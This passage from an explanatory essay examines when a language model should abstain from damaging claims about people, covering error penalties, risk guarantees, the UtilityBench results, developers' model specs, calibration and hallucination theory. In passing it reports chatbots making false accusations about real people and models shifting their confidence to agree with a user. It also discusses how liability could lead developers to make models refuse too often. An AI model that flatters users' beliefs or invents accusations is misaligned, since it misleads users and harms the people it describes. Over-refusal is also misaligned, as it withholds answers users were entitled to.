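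Selective risk also usually counts all errors equally. Two models might each make 100 statements about people and get one wrong, with one giving a wrong birthplace and the other inventing a conviction. If both models assign their errors the same confidence, their risk–coverage curves are identical. But with 1 point for each correct statement and penalties of 1 for the birthplace and 99 for the conviction, they score 98 and 0. Lei and colleagues prove the general result and show that an error-rate curve can even favor the system that does more harm. A test of damaging claims should therefore report results on those claims separately from results on trivial facts.

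### What it takes to guarantee a low error rate

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learning system can achieve. They focused particularly on "perfect learning", in which every answer the system gives is correct. Any system can achieve this by never answering, so the interesting question is whether it can do so while still answering some of the time.

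In some settings, a system can guarantee that every answer it gives is right. One method starts from a set of candidate rules and keeps every rule that classifies all the training examples correctly. The system answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree. If one of the candidates is the true rule, it always stays in the set, so a unanimous answer has to be right. With a finite set of candidates, the share of cases the system must decline to answer shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

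With infinitely many candidates, there may be no such guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, some distributions of cases force a system that must make zero errors to abstain on every case. They find positive results for more favorable distributions. All of this applies to noise-free problems, in which the input fully determines the right answer. If two men are named Corwin Tashbrook and one of them is a thief, a question that gives only the name doesn't determine the right answer, and no amount of training could make a model certain which man the client means.

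Geifman and El-Yaniv accept a small error rate and guarantee, with high probability, that the network stays within it. Their method works with a trained network and requires a score that ranks the network's answers by confidence and a set of examples with known answers. To apply it to damaging claims, a developer would have people check a large sample of the model's claims against reliable records. The developer would also choose a target for selective risk, such as 1%, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

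The method tries a threshold and counts the errors among the claims above it. A lucky sample could make a bad threshold look good, so the method calculates an upper bound on the error rate, which is the true rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors would be only δ. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to gain coverage, and if the bound is too high, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 25,000 examples take only about 15 steps. The method divides δ among the steps to account for the repeated attempts.

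Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on image classifiers with δ set to 0.001. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they set a maximum error rate of 2% for a network that could name five candidate labels per picture. On new pictures, the network answered 59% of the time and was wrong in just under 2% of those answers. When it had to name a single label, it answered only 26% of the time under the same target. An accusation is more like the single-label case, since a model can't sensibly list five possible crimes and be counted as correct if one of them fits.

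This approach only needs the confidence score to rank answers, whereas Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those probabilities contain errors. If the score ranks answers poorly, Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound remains valid, but it may be far above the target or leave very little coverage.

However, the guarantee requires checking many claims. If a developer fixes one threshold in advance and finds no errors among m accepted claims, the upper bound b on the error rate satisfies (1 − b)^m = δ. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of accepted claims are true takes 299 claims with no errors, and showing it for 99.9% takes about 3,000. Any errors increase the number required. If 3 of the 700 most certain claims in the example were false, the observed error rate would be 0.4%, but the bound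 would be about 1.1%, too high to certify a 1% target.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies guarantees of this kind for language models and gives a simple test of whether a target is realistic. Let μ be the model's error rate when it always answers and α the target error rate. Even if every withheld answer would have been wrong, the model must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases to meet the target. In the 1,000-claim example, μ is 6.35%, so a 1% target requires abstaining on at least 5.4% of claims. The actual figure is about 26%, because the model can't reliably separate false claims from true ones and so withholds many true ones too.

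A weak model can have to withhold most of its answers to reach a low error rate. Kotte averaged the results of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. On one set of open-ended questions, about 80% of their answers failed an exact-match check. To get the error rate among the remaining answers down to 10%, any method would have to withhold at least 78% of them all. If a model's answers about private individuals are as unreliable, a safe version of it will answer almost no questions about them from memory.

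These guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. A developer could easily break this assumption by checking claims about politicians and celebrities, whose records are easy to find, and then releasing the model to people who ask about their neighbors. Users can also break it if the labeled questions were neutral but their searches combine a name with "scam", like the ones in the Munich case.

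Kotte tested what happens when the assumption fails by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another where the models' ordinary error rate was above the target. The selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did no better at any setting Kotte tried. A separate monitor correctly certified none of the 16, but using it requires knowing whether each answer was right. Developers seldom get that information for accusations, since the person accused rarely sees the conversation.

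### Denials, hedges and searches

Chow's rule compares one candidate answer with silence, but a model that declines to say Tashbrook has a conviction might instead say he has none, which can be just as much of a guess. The two statements deserve different penalties because a false report of a conviction harms Tashbrook, while a false assurance that he has none harms the client.

Let q be the model's probability that Tashbrook has a conviction, and set the penalty at 99 for a false accusation and 9 for a false assurance. The model should say he has a conviction if q is at least 0.99, say he has none if q is at most 0.1, and abstain in between. It would therefore abstain even if it were 90% sure that he had a conviction.

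But a model can reach the lower end of the band without any information about Tashbrook. If 3% of accountants had a conviction, a model with no training data about him could assign a 97% probability to his not having one. It would report a clean record for every unknown accountant and be wrong about every one who had stolen, the only cases where the client needed a warning. A penalty of 99 for false assurances would prevent this, because 97% confidence would no longer be enough to justify an answer.

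Denials also affect how clients interpret silence. If a model clears most people but gives no answer about Tashbrook, the client may reasonably suspect that it has damaging information. It is probably safer for the model to respond in both cases that it has no reliable information. After an actual search, it can report that it found no conviction in a particular court's records. This describes only the search, so the model can check it, and the client can still look elsewhere.

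Hedging falls between answering and abstaining on the spectrum that Wen and colleagues describe. Suppose that saying "he may have a conviction" provides a fraction a of the plain claim's benefit if he has one, and does a fraction b of its harm if he doesn't. The hedge's expected score is then ap − bλ(1 − p). If a and b are equal, this is a times the plain claim's score, so whenever hedging beats silence, the plain claim scores higher still, and the model never has a reason to hedge.

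A hedge is worthwhile only if it reduces the harm by more than it reduces the benefit. If a hedged claim has half the benefit and a tenth of the harm of an unhedged one, and λ = 99, hedging is the best choice when the model's confidence is between about 95.2% and 99.4%. A warning about a possible side effect of a drug might well meet that condition. A hedged accusation probably wouldn't, since it is almost as likely to drive clients away as an unhedged one.

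Searching is more promising because it can change the probability itself. Suppose a search always settles the question, and its time and money reduce the score by s points. If the search confirms the conviction, the model reports it and earns 1 point. Otherwise the model stays silent. The expected score is p − s, so searching beats silence when s is less than p, and beats making the claim from memory when s is less than λ(1 − p). At 99.5% confidence and λ = 99, the second limit is about 0.5 points, half the value of a right answer. A search that takes little time and money is therefore worthwhile even when the model is already sure enough to speak. Real searches are less reliable, as the mix-ups between people with the same name show, so they are worth somewhat less.

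A model that abstains can also pass the question to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained several models with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 10 down to 0, then arranged them in a chain from most to least cautious. Whenever one abstained, the next one tried. On logic puzzles, the chain reached 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. But the last model was trained with no penalty for errors, so it almost always answers. That is harmless for a puzzle, but it means the least cautious model would handle any accusation that all the others had withheld.

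They also asked the same model again after it abstained, which raised one model's accuracy on the puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5%. On a second try, a model may find a valid line of reasoning for a puzzle, but it can't recall a private person's criminal record that it never learned. Asking again only gives it another chance to invent something, as happened when Riehl kept asking ChatGPT for a summary. If each attempt had a 5% chance of producing a false accusation, ten attempts would produce at least one about 40% of the time. A model that abstains on a damaging claim should therefore pass the question only to something that can supply new evidence, such as a court database or a person who can check one.

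## How large should the penalty for a false accusation be?

Chow's rule turns an error penalty (λ) and a cost of abstaining (C) into a confidence threshold, but someone has to choose both numbers. Using the same penalty for every error would treat a wrong birthplace as seriously as a false claim of a criminal conviction. With λ = 9, a model that is 92% sure of a conviction will state it, and about 8 in every 100 such accusations will be false. With λ = 99, the model would probably withhold most ordinary facts about anyone who isn't famous.

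### What should move λ and C

The penalty therefore has to vary with the claim, and so does the cost of silence. Several features of a claim affect both.

| Feature | Effect on λ | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the allegation | Higher for a sexual offense than for a late tax return | Also higher, since the user has more to fear if it is true |
| Private person or public official | Higher for a private person, who has fewer chances to reply | Higher for an official, whose conduct voters have to judge |
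| Certainty of identification | Higher the more clearly the answer points to one person | Little effect |
| Likely audience | Higher if the user will publish or forward the answer | Higher if the user has a decision that depends on it |
| Public interest in a true answer | Higher, because a false claim misleads the public too | Higher |

The gravity of a charge has a limited effect on the threshold, because it raises both λ and C. With λ = 9 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.80. Multiplying both by ten for a graver charge raises it only to about 0.88, and if they keep growing in the same ratio, it stays below 1 − C/λ, or about 0.89. A developer who wants near certainty before a model calls somebody a child abuser must therefore believe that the harm to an innocent person grows faster with gravity than the benefit of a true warning. That seems plausible for a chatbot, because a worried user can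 look elsewhere, while the person accused may never learn that there is a false claim to correct.

The probability should account for doubt about whether the model has found the right Tashbrook. In the earlier example, that doubt lowered the probability from 99% to 59%. Adjusting λ for it as well would count the same doubt twice. But λ should depend on whether a reader can tell who is meant, because a false story about "a local accountant" harms Tashbrook much less than one that gives his name and firm.

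A model usually doesn't know who will read its answer. Volokh points out in The Volokh Conspiracy that readers may carelessly forward a false statement, and that some legal protections cover a statement only when the speaker makes it to a narrow audience for a particular reason. A false accusation in a press release about Tashbrook should therefore carry a higher penalty than one in an answer to a client's private question. The penalty doesn't need to rise with the number of people who ask privately, because each false answer is already penalized separately.

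Public interest is the easiest factor to misuse. Suppose a voter asks whether Maud Ellerslade, an invented minister, took bribes. If λ is 99 and a developer sets C at 20 because voters need to know, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.79, and roughly one in five accusations made at that threshold will be false. But a false bribery claim before an election also harms voters, so λ should rise too. Doubling it to 198 raises the threshold to about 0.89. That is still low for an accusation made from memory, and when public interest is strong, it is probably better for the model to search than to guess.

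### Legal standards read as penalties

One familiar reference point is the standard of proof in ordinary English and American civil cases, where the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely than not. As a confidence threshold, this is t = 0.5, so λ = 1 and a mistake in either direction is equally bad. A model using this standard would accuse Tashbrook at 51% confidence.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt, p, satisfies 10(1 − p) ≤ p, so p must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. A model that withholds a true accusation loses the 1 point it would have earned, so Blackstone's ratio corresponds to λ = 10. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio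 of a hundred to one, which gives a threshold of about 0.99.

The mapping is only illustrative, because Blackstone may have meant a ratio of outcomes, and a ratio of penalties doesn't produce the same ratio of outcomes. In the earlier example of 1,000 damaging claims, a model with λ = 10 would assert only the 700 claims in which it had 99.5% confidence, because the next group, at 90%, falls just below the threshold. It would make about 3.5 false accusations and withhold 240 true ones, or nearly 70 true accusations withheld for each false one made.

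A court also hears the accused before reaching its level of confidence, and a higher court can correct its mistakes. A model may reach 91% confidence because the words "accountant" and "embezzlement" often occur together. At λ = 10, one in eleven accusations at the threshold would be false, and the people accused would have had no hearing. That penalty looks too low for a model answering from memory.

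### UtilityBench

Another approach is to measure how much different errors matter, as Lei and colleagues did for the 15,000 questions in UtilityBench. Half of the questions have verifiable answers and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise.

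Scoring is as described earlier, with C = 2, except that each question has its own error penalty, L, and declining an unanswerable question earns 1 point.

To estimate L, Lei and colleagues used best–worst scaling, which replaces absolute ratings with comparisons. They made 18,750 sets of four questions and had language models pick the questions in each set where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. Two models judged each set, a third joined if they disagreed, and two more joined if there was still no majority. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry statistical model to combine the choices into one scale. On this scale, if question A has three times the penalty of question B, judges should pick A as the more harmful three times out of four.

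Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the penalties, so Lei and colleagues set the median at 2, citing research in which people weighed losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. The resulting penalties range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of about 5.1.

As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the models' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rankings also agreed among questions from the same dataset, so the correlation didn't come only from both groups ranking medicine above trivia.

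Lei and colleagues then tested 20 models without tools and with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They gave each model a hint to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. To compute the main measure, UtilityAUC, they started with every question unanswered, added the model's responses in order of a confidence score, and averaged the points along the way. UtilityAUC runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best. In the main test, the confidence score recorded only whether the model had answered or refused.

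| Model | Right on answerable questions | Refused when it should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of all 20 models but a lower UtilityAUC than the older GPT-5. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC despite much lower accuracy than Sol. The unequal penalties explain some of this. Answering readily helped Sol's score in fields with small penalties for errors, but hurt it more as the average penalty rose. Sol also answered more than a third of the questions it should have declined, which would have lost it points under a uniform penalty too. Half the benchmark consists of questions that models should decline,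 so the ranking favors cautious models more than ordinary use might.

The choice of C also affects the ranking. When Lei and colleagues varied the penalty for needless refusals, the ranking changed little between 0.5 and 4 but shifted noticeably at 8 and substantially at 16, in Sol's favor.

Switching on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, raised four models' accuracy on answerable questions by between 7 and 18 percentage points but lowered their correct refusals by between 9 and 24. For Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, the loss outweighed the gain, and UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691. It rose by about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna and barely changed for the other two. More reasoning may help a model solve an equation, but it can't supply missing facts, and a model asked about an accusation against an unknown accountant is more likely to lack facts than reasoning.

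Lei and colleagues also tried replacing the hint with an instruction to consider the consequences of a mistake. This helped DeepSeek V4 Flash more than the hint had, but barely helped Qwen3.7 Plus. They conclude that models struggle to estimate these consequences themselves. That is a reason for a developer to supply λ during training instead of leaving it to the model.

Ranking responses by the models' self-reported confidence, from 0 to 100, raised UtilityAUC by about 0.03 to 0.065 in every comparison. Agreement among five answers to the same question added almost nothing or made the ranking worse.

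### Do these costs carry over to reputations?

One UtilityBench question describes two named women in a bar and asks which was a prostitute, without stating that either was. GPT-5.6 Sol named one anyway, and Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.41, slightly less than the 4.77 for a wrong definition of hearsay evidence.

That figure would be far too low for a real person. Suppose the question were about two real women and had an answer, so that refusing lost 2 points (C = 2). The threshold would be (4.41 − 2)/(1 + 4.41), or about 0.45. A model that knew only the two names would be 50% sure of either, so it would score better on average by accusing one of them than by refusing. Even the highest penalty in the benchmark, 104.7, gives a threshold of only about 0.97 when C = 2.

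The low figure is partly due to the instructions, which told the judges to imagine an ordinary adult relying on a wrong answer and consider the harm that would plausibly follow. The instructions don't exclude harm to other people, but they direct attention to the person relying on the answer, who loses little by believing something false about a stranger in a bar. The women are also fictional, so the judges had no real reputations to consider.

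Setting the median at 2 is also a problem, because it determines every threshold. If Lei and colleagues had set it at 20, all the comparisons and ratios would be the same, but the penalty for naming the woman would be 44.1 and the threshold, still with C = 2, would be about 0.93. The ratios are also questionable as measures of harm, because they depend on how consistently judges pick one error as worse than another. Nearly everyone would agree that losing $200 is worse than losing $100, so the scale could put the two far apart even though one loss is only twice the other.

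The numbers therefore don't transfer, but the method might. A developer could collect false claims about invented people, from a wrong birthplace to a murder conviction, and ask judges to compare how much each claim would harm its subject. The judges should include people who have faced false accusations, because students and language models may underestimate the consequences. This would give a defensible ranking, but the developer would still need to set the scale, perhaps by asking how many useful true answers would justify one false claim of a murder conviction.

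### What developers have published

Developers increasingly publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors a model might make while trying to do its task, alongside wrong medication doses. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Ranking no answer above a wrong one implies only that λ is greater than zero, which is compatible with almost any threshold. The ranking also places a hedged false accusation above a confident one, although the difference may be slight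 for the person accused.

The 2025 document's advice on when to express uncertainty refers to the consequences "to the user" of relying on a wrong answer, but Tashbrook isn't the user. Other parts of the document do cover non-users. For instance, the model is supposed to choose actions that cause them little disruption. The privacy rule forbids disclosing private or sensitive information about people and recommends citations for personal data where possible, which would help against invented convictions.

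OpenAI replaced this edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI asks models in the new edition to be truthful about their uncertainty, account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and attend to the circumstances of those affected. Because those affected include people falsely accused of crimes, these principles support a higher λ for damaging claims, but they don't supply a figure.

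Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, but reports that the new one puts more emphasis, in describing its strictest rules, on exposing private information and violating applicable laws. A defamatory answer might count as a violation, though defamation usually requires fault as well as a false statement. The document describes intended behavior, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

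Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, puts more emphasis on character and virtue and less on rules. Under that approach, protecting Tashbrook would depend heavily on the model's own sense of how much an accusation could hurt him. Telling models to consider consequences produced weak results in UtilityBench, which is a reason for caution, although that experiment didn't include a Claude model.

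### Who should choose the number

In practice the developer chooses the penalty, because it designs the training rewards. Its financial interest can differ enormously from the subject's. Suppose a true answer is worth $50 to Tashbrook's client, and a false report of a conviction would cost Tashbrook $50,000 in lost work. Based on his loss, λ is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.999. Now suppose he has a 1 in 50 chance of finding out, and then a 1 in 50 chance of suing and winning $50,000. The developer's expected payment is $20, so a λ based on liability alone would be 0.4, and the model would accuse him at 29% confidence. For the expected payment to match his loss, a court would have to award him $125 million.

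Bad publicity and regulators also give developers reason to avoid false accusations, and many developers presumably care about the people their models describe. OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the aims of its 2025 document. But those pressures are strongest when the subject is famous or likely to sue. Starbuck, who has sued both Meta and Google, is a much greater legal risk than an unknown accountant, so a developer that minimized its own liability would protect private individuals least.

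Liability can also lead a developer to make its model abstain too often. Volokh writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that negligence law should in theory balance the harm of errors against the value of the tool, but that its unpredictability may lead companies to overconstrain their models. Blocking every question about a person who has complained costs a company little, and users who needed a true answer will rarely sue over not getting one.

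Operators, the businesses that build products on a developer's model, have different interests. A recipe app gains nothing from discussing anyone's criminal record, while a service that screens tenants may sell more reports if it flags more people. OpenAI gave operators broad latitude in 2025, expecting that those with overly restrictive rules for users would lose out to competitors. Competition gives a screening service much less reason to avoid wrongly describing an applicant as a thief, because the applicant isn't its customer.

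Users know best how much an abstention hurts them, so they have a good case for influencing C. Their case for lowering λ is much weaker, because someone else suffers if the accusation is false. The 2025 edition nevertheless made expressing uncertainty a guideline, which users can override even implicitly. It would be safer to let users require more caution about anyone, but allow less only for claims that can't seriously hurt another person.

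A legislature could represent people who are neither customers nor users. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, generally argues against new technology-specific statutes because lawmakers lack the detailed knowledge they need, large companies shape the rules, and the rules soon become outdated. He prefers the common law, which judges develop case by case. His objection about lawmakers' knowledge applies strongly to a fixed λ, because the right value depends on the claim and the circumstances.

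Courts can consider those circumstances, but only after the harm and only in the disputes that people bring. Damages compensate the person who sued, not the people who never found out about false claims made about them. A legislature could avoid choosing λ by setting a maximum error rate for damaging claims, measured on private individuals as well as celebrities. An outside tester could check that error rate without knowing the penalty the developer used in training.

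## Can a model's confidence about a person be trusted?

Chow's rule compares a threshold with the model's probability of being right, and the examples so far have assumed that this probability is accurate. If the probability is too high, the model will make accusations that the threshold should have blocked. A developer must therefore get a probability from a system that produces text, then check how often claims assigned that probability turn out to be true.

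### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the example of a weather forecaster. On days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Likewise, when a calibrated model is 90% confident in its claims, about 90% of them are true.

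The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that each span ten percentage points, and finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 65%. If 51 of the 60 are true, accuracy in that bin is 85%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. If 26 of the 40 are true, accuracy is 65% and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

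For abstention to work, a model must also give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster who predicts the yearly average every day is calibrated. Similarly, a model that gave every accountant a 3% probability of having a conviction would be perfectly calibrated if 3% of accountants had one, even with no information about individuals. AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

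Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a standard repair called temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant using 1,000 questions with known answers. Temperature scaling can lower average confidence to match accuracy, but it doesn't change the ranking of answers.

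ECE can also hide errors at the top of the scale. In the earlier example of 1,000 damaging claims, the 700 claims with 99.5% confidence and the 200 with 90% confidence fall into the same ten-point bin. If the first group were right only 98% of the time and the second 95.25% of the time, the two errors would cancel and the bin would show no gap. Yet the model's most confident accusations would be false four times as often as 99.5% confidence implies.

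### Reading confidence from a model that writes text

Researchers have several ways to get a confidence figure from a language model.

| Method | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Almost nothing, but requires access to the probabilities |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true" | One short extra query and access to the probabilities |
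| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "very high" | One short extra query |
| Agreement between samples | Generate several answers and see how many mean the same thing | Several full answers, plus a model to group them |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activity | Access to the model's internals and labeled examples |

Token probabilities apply to one particular wording, but a model can express the same claim in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which divide the probability of a single answer between them. Averaging over tokens can also hide uncertainty about the most important word. Suppose an accusation against Corwin Tashbrook, the invented accountant, has ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.99, and the one that names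 the crime has 0.5. The geometric mean, a common way to combine them, is about 0.92.

P(True) is the probability a model gives when asked directly whether a claim is true, but the raw figure can be badly off. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested it on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the models answered only if raw P(True) reached 0.75, they scored worse than if they had never answered. Moon then used questions with known answers to convert P(True) into a more accurate probability. With a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected figure, the models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right.

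When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the models again did worse at the 0.75 threshold than if they had not answered at all. A correction fitted on PopQA only made the models too cautious on TriviaQA. A correction fitted on questions about celebrities would therefore probably leave a model overconfident about private individuals.

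Anyone can ask a model for its confidence in a chat window, but the confidence it states tends to be too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) asked six post-trained open models how confident they were in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. A model that stated 100% confidence in every option, including the three wrong ones, would have an ECE of 0.75.

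Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own reply than when it appeared in a user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the confidence measure. The researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that post-trained models may shift their confidence to agree with what the user believes, so this approach could backfire for accusations. If a client seems to think Tashbrook is a thief, the model could simply agree instead of estimating how likely that is.

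Even so, inflated figures can rank answers usefully, as they did in UtilityBench.

Agreement among sampled answers is an attractive measure because it compares meanings instead of wordings. Semantic entropy, a popular version, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that all mention embezzlement have an entropy of 0, and an even split between embezzlement and no conviction has an entropy of 0.69. Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler check on 4,326 short factual questions, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. That tradeoff is good for trivia, but a quarter of the answers it still gave were wrong. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models, was wrong in about 13% of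 its remaining answers, so neither model comes close to a threshold of 0.99.

Checking whether a model's answers agree doesn't work when the model repeats the same falsehood, as chatbots allegedly did with the claim that Starbuck took part in the January 6 riot. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers that post-trained models had given with at least 95% confidence and sampled ten new answers to each question. In 68% of cases, the models kept giving the same false name. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 for models that had only been pretrained. For post-trained models it was 0.51, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

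A probe might find information that is missing from the model's answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence each capture only part of the confidence signal in a model's internal activity just before it answers. But when Huang and colleagues read off one model's leading prediction at each layer, they found that confident false answers developed in much the same way as confident true ones, with no early sign that they were false. They did not train a probe to tell the two apart, so one trained on labeled examples might still do so.

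### Why pretraining leaves gaps about people

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model can only learn by encountering them. Arithmetic is systematic. The publication year of *The Shining*, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is arbitrary, and so is Tashbrook's criminal record. His profession might shift the odds slightly, but no rule connects it to a particular charge, court and year.

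Kalai and Vempala proved that a pretrained model will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a predictable rate. Their argument uses a statistical method, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, for estimating how much a sample has missed. When one document is removed at random from the training data, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is the share of facts that appear exactly once. A new document from the same source should have about the same chance of containing a fact missing from the training data.

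A model that matches the statistics of its training text must therefore give unseen facts roughly that much probability. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. The result is approximately:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as falsehoods outnumber truths by more. The proof assumes that:

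- the training documents are independent samples from one source, with no false statements and at most one fact each
- the model generates text without a prompt
- no unseen fact is much more likely than the others to be true.

Relaxing the last assumption weakens the result considerably. *Innovation* (2026) explains that one of the corrections then grows with the size of the training set until the bound is uninformative.

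Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%. The bound allows this smaller increase because miscalibration also rose. In further experiments, which included language models fine-tuned on biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. Repetition made the models more likely to produce facts they had learned well. That helps when the prompt leaves the subject open, which it doesn't when a client asks about Tashbrook.

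Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to models that answer questions and can abstain. In the classification test described earlier, half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random errors, and the cutoff for calling a statement valid is a probability of 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid statements, they prove:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

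The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. If the model accepts a falsehood, it must generate that falsehood with a probability above 1/E. Falsehoods make up half the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2E) of it. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. If the model instead rejects true statements, it gives them very little probability, and most of the probability they should have received goes to falsehoods.

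The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cutoff. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the statements whose probability under the model is above 1/E. Pretraining should keep δ small, because if it were large, multiplying the model's probabilities for those statements by a constant would bring the model closer to its training text.

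For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues add a neat argument. If the training data never answers a question, the model's output can't depend on the right answer, so the answer might as well be drawn at random after training ends. The classifier can then do no better than a coin flip on that question. With probability of at least 99%, this gives:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

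Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the corrections come to about 2 percentage points, so the model should hallucinate at least 18% of the time, minus δ. For a yes-or-no question about a conviction, m is 1, so the formula gives no useful bound. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions where the model isn't allowed to abstain. With two options, the model is wrong at least as often as the best classifier of the same kind.

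This theorem also assumes that the right answers are independent and uniformly random. Criminal records are neither, since most people have none. Many of a model's guesses about people would name the wrong school or birthplace, or be denials that happen to be true, so an s of 20% for facts about people would not mean that a fifth of its statements about them are false accusations.

A model can abstain when unsure and still have confidence that matches its accuracy. For example, if a pretrained model spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays, each has a probability of about 0.3%, and any sensible threshold would lead it to abstain. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* might suggest otherwise, but calibration in the paper's theorems means that the model generates statements about as often as they occur in its training text. A chatbot that always replied "I don't know"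 would be very poorly calibrated in this sense, though it would never make a false accusation. Kalai and colleagues accordingly expect well-trained assistants to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

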